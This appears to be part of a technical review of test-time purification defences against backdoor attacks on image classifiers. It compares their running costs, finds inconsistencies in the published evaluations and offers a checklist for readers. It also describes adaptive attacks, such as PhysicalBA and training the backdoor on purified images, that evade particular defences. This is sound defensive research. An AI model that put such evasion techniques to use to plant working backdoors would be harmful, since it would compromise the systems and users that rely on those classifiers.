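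Frequency-aware defences built for other problems don't necessarily work against backdoors. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, found that the damage in adversarial examples tends to increase with frequency, so their purifier preserves the low frequencies. At each diffusion step, it copies the low-frequency amplitudes from the suspect picture and keeps the low-frequency phase close to that picture's. With a smooth backdoor trigger, this would probably copy the trigger into the purified picture. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, also study purification against adversarial attacks rather than backdoors.

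*A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) addresses backdoors during training. It compares the DCT spectra of clean images and images with patch triggers, and finds the largest difference in the seventh band. It adds noise to the high frequencies of training images to imitate possible triggers. An API customer can't retrain the model, but could use a similar comparison to decide which bands to test for patches.

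Miah and Bi's tests cover only a small part of the frequency domain. They cite FIBA and DUBA as frequency-based attacks but include neither among the ten attacks they test. Lite-BD deletes one frequency band at a time, which suits a trigger like SIG that is concentrated at a single frequency. FreqDoor spreads its trigger over several bands the attacker selects, so deleting one may leave enough of the others for the backdoor to work. Lite-BD could delete bands in pairs, but ten bands make 45 pairs, and each pair would be another chance for a clean image's label to change.

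## Counting the time, memory and queries each image costs

Miah and Bi also object that purifiers use too much computing. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, cleaning an image took an average of 0.05 seconds with Lite-BD, 1.70 with ZIP and 6.17 with SampDetox. They therefore describe Lite-BD as 34 times as fast as ZIP and 123 times as fast as SampDetox.

Besides taking time to run, the restoration model has to fit in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). If the purifier also queries the protected model for extra labels, those queries add to the API bill.

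### What makes a purifier slow

A diffusion model runs its whole network once for every denoising step, so the number of steps largely determines how long purification takes. SampDetox's two rounds take 140 steps in total. Yang and colleagues measured 0.495 seconds per image, including 0.044 seconds for the classifier, which leaves about 3 milliseconds per step.

BDFirewall uses only 20 denoising steps, but they still take up most of its time. Li and colleagues cleaned a batch of 64 images in 0.65 seconds with denoising and 0.02 seconds without it. Finding patches, repainting them and subtracting overlays therefore took about 3% of the total.

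Larger images and larger networks make each step slower. The table gives published times in seconds per image. A dash means the team did not time that purifier.

| Purifier | Yang and colleagues: RTX 4090, 32 × 32 | Miah and Bi: GPU not named, 32 × 32 | Yu and colleagues: A100, 256 × 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | – | – | 0.005 |
| BDMAE | 0.474 | – | 0.209 |
| Sancdifi | 0.452 | – | – |
| ZIP | 13.917 | 1.70 | 1.04 |
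| ZIP with DDIM | 0.353 | – | – |
| SampDetox | 0.495 | 6.17 | 12.21 |
| SampDetox with DDIM | 0.065 | – | – |
| DataElixir | – | – | 15.29 |
| Lite-BD | – | 0.05 | – |
| SemPurify | – | – | 0.51 |

SemPurify is fairly fast but needs the most memory of the six purifiers that Yu and colleagues timed, because it uses Stable Diffusion. Its memory use peaked at 5.8 GB, compared with 1.7 GB for SampDetox, 1.6 GB for ZIP and 0.5 GB for BDMAE.

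SampDetox was 28 times as fast as ZIP in one column and slower than ZIP in the other two. A different number of denoising steps could explain this reversal, but different GPUs can't.

### How DDIM skips steps

DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) is a way of running an existing diffusion model with fewer steps. The ordinary method goes from step *t* to step *t* − 1, adds a little fresh noise and runs the network again. DDIM uses the network's noise prediction *ẑ* to estimate the finished picture:

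*x̂*₀ = (*x*ₜ − √(1 − *ᾱ*ₜ) *ẑ*) / √*ᾱ*ₜ

It then puts some of the same predicted noise back, which takes it directly to a much earlier step *s*:

*x*ₛ = √*ᾱ*ₛ *x̂*₀ + √(1 − *ᾱ*ₛ) *ẑ*

Yang and colleagues cut SampDetox's network runs from 140 to seven by jumping 20 steps at a time. The network needs no retraining, and the jumps had almost no effect on their scores. With the jumps, purification added 0.022 seconds to the classifier's time, almost exactly a twentieth of what it added without them.

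Skipping steps did more harm in BDFirewall. When Li and colleagues cut the number of steps from 20 to five, the time for 64 images fell from 0.65 to 0.29 seconds, but PA against Blended dropped by 13 points. Users therefore have reason to check accuracy again after turning DDIM on.

### Did later comparisons use it?

Neither Miah and Bi nor Yu and colleagues mention DDIM, and their times suggest that they ran SampDetox without it. In Yu and colleagues' test, SampDetox's 12.21 seconds for 140 steps works out to 0.087 seconds per step. At that speed, ZIP's 1.04 seconds would allow only about 12 of the 1,000 steps that Li and colleagues attribute to it. The two purifiers used similar amounts of memory, so their networks were probably of similar size. ZIP therefore seems to have used a shortcut that SampDetox did not.

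With seven steps, SampDetox would have taken roughly 0.6 seconds in that test, close to SemPurify's 0.51. On Miah and Bi's machine, it would have taken roughly 0.3 seconds instead of 6.17. These estimates suggest that most of SampDetox's apparent slowness comes from how the testers ran it.

The complaint about cost is fair to diffusion purifiers run at full length, but the SampDetox paper had already presented a much faster version that uses DDIM. The paper reports that an image takes 11 times as long with standard SampDetox as with no defence, and 1.5 times as long with the DDIM version.

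### BDFirewall's 111-fold speed-up

Li and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 111 times, which depends on cleaning many images at once. The table gives their times in seconds for the whole batch.

| Images in the batch | ZIP | SampDetox | BDFirewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.49 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 39.68 | 118.77 | 0.65 |
| 128 | 80.50 | 238.48 | 0.81 |

The 111-fold speedup compares BDFirewall with ZIP on a batch of 128 images, although the times in the table give a ratio of 99. For a single image, BDFirewall is only about three times as fast as SampDetox. A driver-assistance system that classifies each frame as it arrives would get the smaller speedup, while someone sorting an archive in batches could get the larger one.

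ZIP gains from batches because its code packs 64 small images into one 256 × 256 picture and restores them together. SampDetox is slower in batches. At 0.40 seconds each, cleaning 128 images one after another would take about 51 seconds, but the batch took 238. Slow code may be the cause, since the published algorithm loops over individual pixels in its second round. Li and colleagues also report that BDFirewall is up to 294 times as fast as SampDetox, but that figure would fall to about 63 if SampDetox cleaned the images one at a time.

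### Lite-BD's times seem to leave out clean images

Lite-BD stops early if resizing changes the model's label, but a clean image normally keeps its label and so goes through every frequency band.

The published times appear to cover only triggered images. For each attack, the table lists the time and the share of triggered images that still got the target label after resizing, a stage Miah and Bi tested separately. Both columns are for CIFAR-10 and the Real-ESRGAN version.

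| Attack | Still given the target label after resizing (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | 0.0 | 0.02 |
| BppAttack | 2.4 | 0.06 |
| Blended | 3.8 | 0.02 |
| BadNets | 4.0 | 0.02 |
| WaNet | 6.6 | 0.02 |
| Trojan | 11.3 | 0.03 |
| Poison-Ink | 16.5 | 0.04 |
| LF | 94.4 | 0.12 |
| SIG | 95.3 | 0.11 |

Except for BppAttack, the times are consistent with about 0.02 seconds for an image that stops early and about 0.12 seconds for one that goes through the bands. If half the timed images had been clean, every average would have been around 0.07 seconds or more. ZIP and SampDetox do the same amount of work on every image, but they were also unusually slow on BppAttack, so the machine was probably busier or slower during that test.

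An ordinary clean image should therefore take about 0.12 seconds. On Miah and Bi's figures, this makes Lite-BD about 51 times as fast as SampDetox and 14 times as fast as ZIP. If SampDetox with DDIM takes 0.3 seconds, as estimated, Lite-BD is between two and three times as fast.

Rounding also inflates the 123-times speed-up that Miah and Bi report for the Real-ESRGAN version. Its ten CIFAR-10 times average 0.057 seconds, not 0.05, which lowers the speed-up to 108 times. The SwinIR version averages 0.058 seconds, so the two versions are about equally fast, despite the reported speed-ups of 123 and 103 times.

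### Paying for each region

TRIM's running time depends on how many regions it repaints and how it repaints them. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy timed two options for each on an RTX 4090, using images of about 256 × 256 pixels.

| Part | Slower option | Faster option |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the picture into regions | Segment Anything: 0.53 s, 7.0 GB | MobileSAM: 0.022 s, 0.08 GB |
| Repainting a region | Stable Diffusion: 5.87 s, 4.85 GB | Classical inpainting: 0.02 s, no GPU memory |

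An ImageNet-10 picture has about 52 candidate regions at TRIM's usual setting. Repainting them all with Stable Diffusion would take about five minutes, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report only about 7 seconds of repainting per image. Their reported times work out to 0.14 seconds per region across all their region-size settings, which is far too fast for Stable Diffusion and too slow for classical inpainting. They don't explain the difference, so a user should time the code before relying on either figure.

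TRIM's cache of earlier verdicts reduces both repainting and queries. The table shows the share of candidate regions that still needed repainting as the cache filled up.

| Images already processed | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 37% | 76% |
| 500 | 17% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 28% |

The cache does not explain the missing minutes. Even after 1,000 images, about 14 regions per ImageNet-10 picture would still need repainting, which would take 84 seconds with Stable Diffusion. The cache would probably also save less time for a service whose pictures vary more than those in a ten-class dataset.

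Accepting looser matches in the cache is a poor way to save more time. In a test on ImageNet-10, lowering the similarity needed for a match from 0.95 to 0.80 saved half a second per image but cut clean accuracy from 73.1% to 24.9%. Presumably many harmless regions were given verdicts cached for different content.

### A million images a month

Suppose a service sends a million images a month to a paid API, almost all of them clean, and uses Lite-BD with ten bands. Each image that keeps its label after resizing needs 12 calls: one for the original, one for the resized copy and ten for the filtered copies. The monthly total is 12 million calls instead of one million. If resizing changed the labels of 10% of clean images, those images would need only two calls each and the total would be 11 million.

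| Purifier | Calls for a typical clean image | Calls a month |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP, SampDetox, BDFirewall or SemPurify | 1 | 1 million |
| Lite-BD with ten bands | 12 | 12 million |
| TRIM on ImageNet-10 pictures, after 1,000 images | About 15 | 15 million |
| Sancdifi | About 2,000 | 2 billion |

Running time can be a poor measure of the cost of queries. Sancdifi needs about 2,000 predictions per image, yet it took less than half a second in Yang and colleagues' test because the classifier ran on their own machine. Most users could not afford to run it through an API.

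Calls also take time. If each took a tenth of a second, Lite-BD's 12 calls would take 1.2 seconds when made one after another, ten times as long as its own processing. Sending the filtered copies together would shorten the wait without reducing the bill.

Li and colleagues forbid queries for this reason, and the example supports them. On Yang and colleagues' figures, SampDetox with DDIM would need about six hours of GPU time a month for purification and no extra calls. Lite-BD would need about 33 hours on Miah and Bi's machine, plus 11 million extra calls. Even if SampDetox took 0.3 seconds per image, Lite-BD would be cheaper only if the API charged less per call than the price of about 0.02 seconds of GPU time, and a commercial API probably charges more. Lite-BD is a better deal for someone who runs the protected model on their own hardware or pays a flat fee.

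A user who is worried about one particular label can make far fewer calls. If the danger is a forged document that the model marks as "genuine", the user only needs to check images with that label. If 5% of the million images get it, Lite-BD would make 12 calls for each of those 50,000 and one for each of the rest, or 1.55 million in all. The other 95% would also avoid any damage from purification. This doesn't work if the user can't tell which label an attacker would want.

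## Judging a published evaluation

Most of the evidence about purifiers comes from papers that propose a new one and compare it with older ones. These comparisons look similar, but differences in their details can change a score from almost 0% to almost 100%.

### The usual design

The testers take a public dataset, add a trigger to some of the training images and train a classifier on the result. They then purify test images with and without the trigger and record CA, PA and ASR. They repeat this with several attacks and with several older purifiers, called baselines. The table shows the main settings in five papers.

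| Tested by | Datasets | Classifier | Share of training images poisoned | BadNets patch on small images | Attack code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues (ZIP) | CIFAR-10, traffic signs, Imagenette | ResNet-34 | 5% | 2 × 2 | BackdoorBox |
| Yang and colleagues (SampDetox) | CIFAR-10, traffic signs, Tiny-ImageNet | PreAct-ResNet18 | Not stated | 3 × 3 | BackdoorBench settings |
| Yu and colleagues (SemPurify) | CIFAR-10, traffic signs, Imagenette | ResNet-34 | 5% | 2 × 2 | BackdoorBox |
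| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (TRIM) | CIFAR-10, ImageNet-10 | ResNet-50 | 10% | 3 × 3 and 7 × 7 | Not named |
| Miah and Bi (Lite-BD) | CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, traffic signs | ResNet-18; VGG-11 for signs | Not stated | 6 × 6 | Not named |

BackdoorBox and BackdoorBench are toolkits with ready-made code for the common attacks. They make a test easier to repeat, but two papers can still use the same name for different triggers. The BadNets trigger is a randomly generated pattern in the ZIP paper and a black-and-white checkerboard in the SampDetox paper.

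Differences in an attack's settings can change the results a lot. Yu and colleagues tested two versions of Blended on CIFAR-10, one with a random pattern mixed in at a rate of 0.2 and the other with a Hello Kitty cartoon at 0.1. After purification with ZIP, PA was 58.14% for the first and 75.82% for the second. If one paper had reported only the first figure for "Blended" and another only the second, a reader might have thought they disagreed about ZIP.

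Most tests use only the all-to-one setting, in which the attack aims to give every triggered image the same label. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10. With ShrinkPad, the attack success rate of Blended was 7.10% in the all-to-one setting and 40.10% in the all-to-all setting.

The type of network and the poisoning rate seem to matter less, although each finding comes from one purifier. Yang and colleagues tested SampDetox with three classifiers on CIFAR-10, and the ASR for BadNets was between 2.11% and 2.67% for all three. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy varied the share of poisoned training images from 5% to 20%, and TRIM kept the ASR below 6% throughout.

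### What "state-of-the-art attacks" means

Miah and Bi describe the ten attacks they test as state of the art, but all ten date from 2017 to 2022. BadNets and Blended are the oldest, and BppAttack and Poison-Ink, an attack with an invisible trigger, are the newest. Miah and Bi cite a 2025 attack that hides its trigger in an image's pixels, its frequencies and the network's internal features, but they don't test it. BppAttack is also the newest of the ten attacks in the 2024 SampDetox paper.

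Yu and colleagues justify their choice of five older attacks on classifiers by saying that these cover the main types and still appear in recent studies. The first reason is good if they have identified the main types correctly. The second is weaker, because researchers may keep using an attack mainly to compare their results with earlier papers.

Some designers do test newer attacks. Yu and colleagues used BadCLIP, a 2024 attack, against CLIP, and Li, Zhu and colleagues used WaveAttack, also from 2024, against BDFirewall. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested VSSC, a 2023 attack whose triggers are visible, meaningful content that differs from image to image. On ImageNet-10, VSSC had an ASR of 91.61% with no defence, 58.90% with ShrinkPad, 41.20% with ZIP and 5.13% with TRIM.

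Whether an evaluation includes triggers that contradict the purifier's assumptions matters more than how recent its attacks are. Such triggers include large patches for a method that blurs and whole-image patterns for one that repaints regions. Newer attacks aren't necessarily harder to stop. TRIM did worse against the input-aware attack, from 2020, than against the newer VSSC. In Miah and Bi's tests on CIFAR-10, BadNets defeated both ZIP and SampDetox, and Lite-BD's lowest PA was for SIG, from 2019. Attackers designed many of the later triggers to escape human inspectors or detectors, and a purifier relies on neither.

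### Lite-BD's main results

The table gives the averages that Miah and Bi published for their ten attacks. Each cell shows CA, PA and ASR, in percent. They did not report PA without a defence.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 / – / 99.9 | 93.7 / – / 99.9 | 93.3 / – / 87.6 |
| ShrinkPad | 69.6 / 36.0 / 39.0 | 28.1 / 20.2 / 45.1 | 8.2 / 5.6 / 17.3 |
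| ZIP | 87.9 / 51.2 / 40.4 | 86.7 / 56.8 / 36.9 | 92.9 / 70.3 / 38.0 |
| SampDetox | 77.9 / 49.8 / 29.4 | 84.3 / 71.3 / 23.3 | 87.5 / 78.3 / 24.2 |
| Lite-BD with Real-ESRGAN | 88.2 / 82.1 / 7.2 | 73.4 / 64.2 / 11.3 | 82.6 / 68.0 / 20.0 |
| Lite-BD with SwinIR | 86.3 / 73.6 / 8.3 | 79.3 / 59.9 / 17.5 | 90.6 / 62.3 / 27.7 |

On CIFAR-10, Lite-BD with Real-ESRGAN had the best average on all three scores. On the other two datasets, ZIP had the highest CA and SampDetox the highest PA.

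The next table compares PA for each attack. Each cell lists the figure for whichever version of Lite-BD did better, then the figures for ZIP and SampDetox.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.1 / 2.2 / 3.4 | 80.7 / 0.0 / 25.6 | 51.9 / 60.4 / 80.9 |
| Blended | 83.8 / 72.4 / 64.8 | 61.6 / 68.4 / 77.3 | 65.7 / 36.0 / 79.7 |
| WaNet | 87.7 / 82.7 / 73.7 | 81.8 / 83.5 / 85.4 | 92.6 / 92.8 / 88.7 |
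| SIG | 51.6 / 7.9 / 30.9 | 56.0 / 8.6 / 62.4 | 62.6 / 41.3 / 45.1 |
| Clean-label | 87.9 / 2.2 / 8.4 | 67.9 / 0.1 / 19.2 | 91.6 / 92.1 / 88.0 |
| BppAttack | 90.3 / 83.2 / 76.9 | 87.0 / 86.9 / 90.8 | 85.7 / 93.1 / 88.9 |
| Trojan | 80.6 / 78.6 / 70.2 | 78.1 / 84.8 / 83.0 | 52.7 / 87.5 / 84.4 |
| LF | 89.3 / 25.4 / 51.1 | 71.3 / 63.2 / 58.5 | 77.7 / 23.9 / 52.7 |
| Poison-Ink | 77.9 / 82.8 / 75.3 | 44.9 / 90.7 / 89.2 | 62.7 / 92.4 / 88.2 |
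| LIRA | 89.0 / 74.6 / 73.6 | 43.5 / 81.7 / 81.7 | 80.4 / 83.0 / 85.7 |

ZIP or SampDetox beat both versions of Lite-BD in one of the ten tests on CIFAR-10, seven on Fashion-MNIST and eight on traffic signs. Some of these gaps are tiny, as with WaNet on traffic signs, but others are large. Against Poison-Ink on Fashion-MNIST, Lite-BD's PA was about half of ZIP's.

On traffic signs, Lite-BD's PA was more than 20 points below the best rival's in three of the ten tests, though Miah and Bi call its CA and PA comparable to its rivals' in most cases.

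Choosing the better version of Lite-BD for each attack, as Miah and Bi do when they count its wins on Fashion-MNIST, also overstates its performance. A user has to pick one version without knowing the attack, and the wrong one can perform much worse. Against Trojan on traffic signs, PA was 52.7% with Real-ESRGAN and 9.6% with SwinIR.

Lite-BD's advantage is clearest against LF, where it had the highest PA on all three datasets, and against the BadNets and clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. These attacks raise its average on CIFAR-10 considerably. Against the six attacks left on that dataset after also excluding SIG, its better version beat ZIP by an average of about six points.

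Miah and Bi also tested Lite-BD with three more networks on CIFAR-10 and concluded that it works with any model. They report PA and ASR for these networks but not CA after purification, so the results don't show how much accuracy a user would lose on clean images.

### The lowest ASR can belong to the worst purifier

Miah and Bi write that Lite-BD with Real-ESRGAN had the lowest average ASR on traffic signs, at 20.0%, but ShrinkPad's is lower in their table, at 17.3%. ShrinkPad also left the classifier with a CA of 8.2% and a PA of 5.6%, so it stopped attacks mostly by making nearly every sign unrecognisable.

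Another defence, FLARE, had a similar problem in tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy. It cut the ASR of a physical-patch attack on ImageNet-10 from 88.64% to 6.37%, but CA fell from 79.75% to 16.33%.

Measures of image quality have the opposite fault, because an image that still contains its trigger can score well. Yu and colleagues compared purified images with the originals using SSIM and another similarity measure, PSNR. BDMAE scored best in most settings because it leaves most of each image unchanged. When it fails to find the trigger, the trigger remains in the image, and BDMAE's average ASR was between 26% and 40%.

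### Adding PA and ASR

The published scores can be checked against each other. Suppose a tester purifies 100 triggered images, ten of which really belong to the target class. For the other 90, the true label and the target label differ, so an image can count towards PA or ASR but not both. For the ten, the two labels are the same, and a correct answer counts towards both. PA and ASR can therefore add up to at most 110%. More generally, if a share *q* of the images belong to the target class,

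PA + ASR ≤ 1 + *q*

If the tester leaves out the target class, the limit is 1.

*Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* reports BadNets results without a defence that are very close to this limit. On CIFAR-10, where each class is a tenth of the test set, ASR was 99.98% and PA was 10.00%. On traffic signs, PA was 5.70%, which matches a target class with 720 of the 12,630 test images.

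All of Miah and Bi's results on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST are within the limit of 110%. On traffic signs, however, Lite-BD with Real-ESRGAN had a PA of 80.4% and an ASR of 51.5% against LIRA, for a total of 131.9%. That would require at least 31.9% of the images to belong to the target class, but no class makes up more than about 6% of the standard test set.

An unusual selection of test images wouldn't explain the result either, if the testers used the same images for every purifier. SampDetox had a PA of 85.7% and an ASR of 15.2% against the same attack. If 31.9% of the images belonged to the target class, correct answers on the other images could add at most 68.1 points to its PA. Correct answers on the target class could add at most 15.2 points, since each of them also counts towards ASR. Its PA could then be no higher than 83.3%, which is below the reported 85.7%.

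Miah and Bi do not explain the LIRA figures. One figure may be a misprint, or PA and ASR may come from different images or separate runs.

### Did every purifier get the same images?

ZIP's results on traffic signs also exceed the limit for the standard test set. Its PA and ASR add up to more than 106% for seven of the ten attacks, and to 113.4% for Blended.

Miah and Bi must have measured PA for ShrinkPad and ZIP on different sets of Fashion-MNIST images. If the ASR is 100%, the model has given every image the target label, so it is right only on images that really belong to the target class, and PA equals that class's share of the test images. ShrinkPad had an ASR of 100% and a PA of 10.0% against BppAttack, as expected for a full test set with ten equal classes. ZIP had an ASR of 100% and a PA of 0.0% against BadNets, so its test images can't have included any from the target class.

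On traffic signs, the difference seems to have favoured Lite-BD. ZIP's and SampDetox's ASRs were never below 12.3%, while Lite-BD's was sometimes zero. This is most likely because about 13% of ZIP's and SampDetox's test images belonged to the target class, and the model's correct answers on them counted as successful attacks. Lite-BD's figures appear to leave such images out. With Real-ESRGAN against LF, for example, PA was 77.7% and ASR was 0.0%. If the target class had been included, an ASR of zero would mean that the model got every image in that class wrong.

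A rough correction changes the ranking. If 13.4% of SampDetox's images belonged to the target class and the model recognised 87.5% of them, the same as its average CA, these correct answers would account for 11.7 points of SampDetox's average ASR of 24.2%. Leaving out the target class would then give an ASR of (24.2 − 11.7) / (100 − 13.4), or about 14%. Lite-BD's lower average was 20.0%. This is only an estimate because the true share of target-class images is unknown, but Miah and Bi's figures are not good evidence that Lite-BD stops more attacks on traffic signs than SampDetox does.

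### Other figures that don't fit together

Some of Miah and Bi's published averages don't match the ten results they summarise. For SampDetox on Fashion-MNIST, the ten CA figures average 78.1%, but the published average is 84.3%. The CA for BadNets is 25.6%, the same as the PA beside it, although CA is at least 60.5% for every other attack. A BadNets CA of about 88% would produce the published average, so someone probably copied the PA into the CA column.

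SampDetox's average PA should also be 67.3% instead of 71.3% on Fashion-MNIST, and 52.8% instead of 49.8% on CIFAR-10. The second correction moves SampDetox ahead of ZIP. Lite-BD still ranks first on CIFAR-10, and SampDetox still ranks first on Fashion-MNIST.

The TRIM paper has a similar problem in its untargeted tests, in which the attacker wants any wrong answer. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy count every incorrect prediction as a successful attack, so an ASR of 2.32% for BadNets means that the model classified 97.68% of the purified triggered images correctly. That is higher than its accuracy on clean images, which was 76.15% with the purifier and 89.45% without it. They may have counted only images that the model could already classify, but they don't say so.

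Some figures in the test with 7 × 7 patches may come from the classifier trained with 3 × 3 patches. In the 7 × 7 test, TRIM appears to increase CA for the BadNets classifier from 82.31% to 87.20%, which would be surprising for a method that repaints parts of clean pictures. In the 3 × 3 test, CA fell from 91.29% to 87.22% after TRIM, almost the same final figure. ShrinkPad's CA was exactly 70.37% in both tests. Classifiers trained on different triggers would rarely agree so closely.

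### One purifier in six papers

Six papers report how well ZIP stops BadNets on CIFAR-10. The one by Li, Zhu and colleagues is the BDFirewall paper.

| Tested by | Patch | Classifier | ASR after ZIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 2 × 2 | ResNet-34 | 5.53 |
| Yu and colleagues | 2 × 2 | ResNet-34 | 0.90 |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 7.17 |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 3 × 3 | ResNet-50 | 5.56 |
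| Li, Zhu and colleagues | 3 × 3 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 81.10 |
| Miah and Bi | 6 × 6 | ResNet-18 | 100.0 |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 7 × 7 | ResNet-50 | 39.12 |

The first two rows have the same patch size, network, poisoning rate and toolkit, yet their ASRs are 5.53% and 0.90%. The gap may come entirely from whether each team counted images that already belonged to the target class. On traffic signs, no purifier in Shi and colleagues' tests had an ASR below 5.53%, just under the target class's share of 5.70%, which suggests that they included those images. Yu and colleagues probably left them out, since several of their ASRs on traffic signs were below 1%. On CIFAR-10, including them could add up to ten points to the ASR.

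Patch size is the best-supported cause of the larger differences. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy varied patch size within one paper, and ZIP's ASR rose from 5.56% to 39.12%, though the odd CA figures make this comparison less certain. They also enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 224 × 224 pixels and don't say whether they added the patch before or after resizing. A 7 × 7 patch covers almost 5% of a 32 × 32 image, but on the enlarged image it would cover only the area of one original pixel.

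Patch size can't fully explain the differences in attack success rate (ASR). Li, Zhu and colleagues measured an ASR of 81.10% with a 3 × 3 patch, far above the other two results for that size. The 6 × 6 patch also had a higher ASR than the 7 × 7 patch.

The teams also used different diffusion models and different values of λ, which controls how long ZIP follows the blurred picture. Shi and colleagues set λ to 10 for BadNets, while Yang and colleagues set it to 2. Nobody has measured how much either difference affects the ASR for BadNets on CIFAR-10.

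### Two purifiers that fail on the same attacks

SampDetox's results for BadNets vary even more. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was 2.11% in its designers' tests with a 3 × 3 patch, 1.04% in Yu and colleagues' with a 2 × 2 patch, and 98.8% in Miah and Bi's with a 6 × 6 patch. Miah and Bi's results for ZIP suggest that they didn't run SampDetox badly. The table shows the ASR, in percent, for the eight attacks included in both their CIFAR-10 tests and Yang and colleagues'.

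| Attack | SampDetox, Yang and colleagues | SampDetox, Miah and Bi | ZIP, Yang and colleagues | ZIP, Miah and Bi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.11 | 98.8 | 7.17 | 100.0 |
| Clean-label | 1.55 | 93.8 | 2.06 | 100.0 |
| LF | 3.02 | 40.0 | 5.85 | 74.8 |
| SIG | 11.03 | 30.7 | 36.58 | 92.0 |
| Blended | 1.96 | 6.3 | 8.72 | 6.4 |
| Trojan | 1.86 | 5.4 | 7.10 | 4.7 |
| WaNet | 5.59 | 5.4 | 8.36 | 5.4 |
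| BppAttack | 6.15 | 4.4 | 7.20 | 4.7 |

For both purifiers, the two teams' results roughly agree on the last four attacks and differ widely on the first four. A mistake in running SampDetox would not make ZIP fail on the same attacks, so the cause is more likely to be in the attacks themselves or in the classifiers trained on them.

Yang and colleagues used a 3 × 3 patch for BadNets, while Miah and Bi used a 6 × 6 one. A difference in patch size may also explain the clean-label results. Yang and colleagues reused their BadNets patch for that attack, and Miah and Bi may have done the same, but they don't give the size of their clean-label patch.

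We can only guess at the causes for SIG and LF. Yang and colleagues used SIG stripes with three waves across the image, while Miah and Bi state neither the number of waves nor their strength. LF covers the whole image, so patch size is irrelevant. Yang and colleagues' LF trigger was extremely faint (a visibility of 0.005 on their scale), and a stronger one would be harder to remove. The type of network is a less likely cause, since LF's ASR after SampDetox stayed between 3.02% and 3.86% with the three classifiers Yang and colleagues tried.

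Testers could settle such questions by publishing their backdoored classifiers and triggered test images, so that other teams could run any purifier on the same material. Default settings in a toolkit are a weaker substitute, because each team still trains its own classifiers and may change the trigger.

### A checklist for readers

1. Find the trigger's size, strength and position, and the size of the image when the testers added it. If these are missing, the result can't be compared with anyone else's.
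2. Look at the scores with no defence. In Miah and Bi's tests on traffic signs, the clean-label attack had an ASR of only 48.0% before purification, so a low ASR afterwards is less impressive. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the same dataset, BadNets had an ASR of 62.31% and a PA of 3.16% with no defence. About a third of the triggered images therefore got some other wrong label, which is strange for a classifier with a CA of 95.18%.
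3. Read CA, PA and ASR together, separately for each attack. If a paper leaves out PA, assume that some of the attacks it stopped still ended in wrong answers.
4. Work out whether ASR includes images from the target class. If a purifier restores most images correctly but its ASR never falls below that class's share of the test set, it probably does.
5. Add PA and ASR, and recalculate a few averages. This takes minutes and can expose misprints or results from different sets of images.
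6. Compare each baseline's scores with those in its designers' own paper. Designers may have chosen favourable settings, and rivals may have chosen poor ones, so neither figure is automatically right. Give little weight to a large win over a baseline if nobody has explained why the baseline did so much worse than in its own paper.
7. If the new purifier has several versions or settings, follow one of them through all the results.
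8. Check the number of test images and whether the testers repeated the experiment. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy ran TRIM with five random seeds, and the standard deviation of its ASR was always below one point. Differences between papers are often far larger, so a small error bar doesn't mean another team would get the same result.
9. Ask which triggers the purifier should find hardest, given how it works, and whether the testers included them. Check also whether they tried an attacker who knows the defence.

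## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Most attacks used to test purifiers were not designed to get past a particular blur or diffusion model. A real attacker may have read the purifier's paper and downloaded its code. An adaptive attack is one built by someone who knows the defence.

Most purifier papers assume that the attacker controls training, which makes it easy to adapt to the defence. The attacker can plant a backdoor, run the purifier on some triggered images, check whether the trigger still works and retrain if it doesn't, all before any customer uses the model. Success against ten published attacks is therefore little evidence that a purifier would stop this attacker, who needs only one trigger that works.

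### An attack built to survive ShrinkPad

ShrinkPad, which shrinks and pads the image, did well in its designers' first tests. A year later, five of the six designers published PhysicalBA, an attack that evades ShrinkPad by training the network on randomly transformed poisoned images.

*Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* reports how well three defences stop PhysicalBA. The figures are ASRs in percent.

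| Dataset | No defence | ShrinkPad | Blur | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.73 | 90.50 | 1.09 | 4.33 |
| Traffic signs | 100.00 | 100.00 | 5.53 | 6.57 |
| Imagenette | 72.94 | 96.81 | 32.40 | 10.91 |

On Imagenette, ShrinkPad made the attack stronger. The network had learned the trigger from transformed pictures, and ShrinkPad applies the same kind of transformation to ordinary pictures.

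ZIP stopped PhysicalBA on all three datasets, and BDFirewall also stopped it, but PhysicalBA was not designed to get past either defence. Only ShrinkPad faced an adaptive attack in these tests.

### Training the backdoor on purified images

Shi and colleagues also tested ZIP against an attacker who knows how it works. They added a trigger to 5% of the training images, purified those images with ZIP, gave them the target label and trained a new classifier on the result, so the classifier learned to respond to whatever ZIP leaves of the trigger. At test time they used the original trigger. They report the results as percentages and don't name the dataset.

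| Treatment of the test image | BadNets: CA | PA | ASR | Blended: CA | PA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.36 | 76.05 | 24.00 | 85.42 | 48.30 | 21.83 |
| ShrinkPad | 69.32 | 70.44 | 10.34 | 75.10 | 47.13 | 11.71 |
| Blur without restoration | 80.58 | 70.70 | 31.41 | 78.47 | 37.04 | 63.61 |
| ZIP, blur and greyscale | 58.01 | 28.02 | 79.89 | 75.79 | 33.01 | 75.21 |
| ZIP, blur only | 82.39 | 77.29 | 18.47 | 81.63 | 51.32 | 28.83 |
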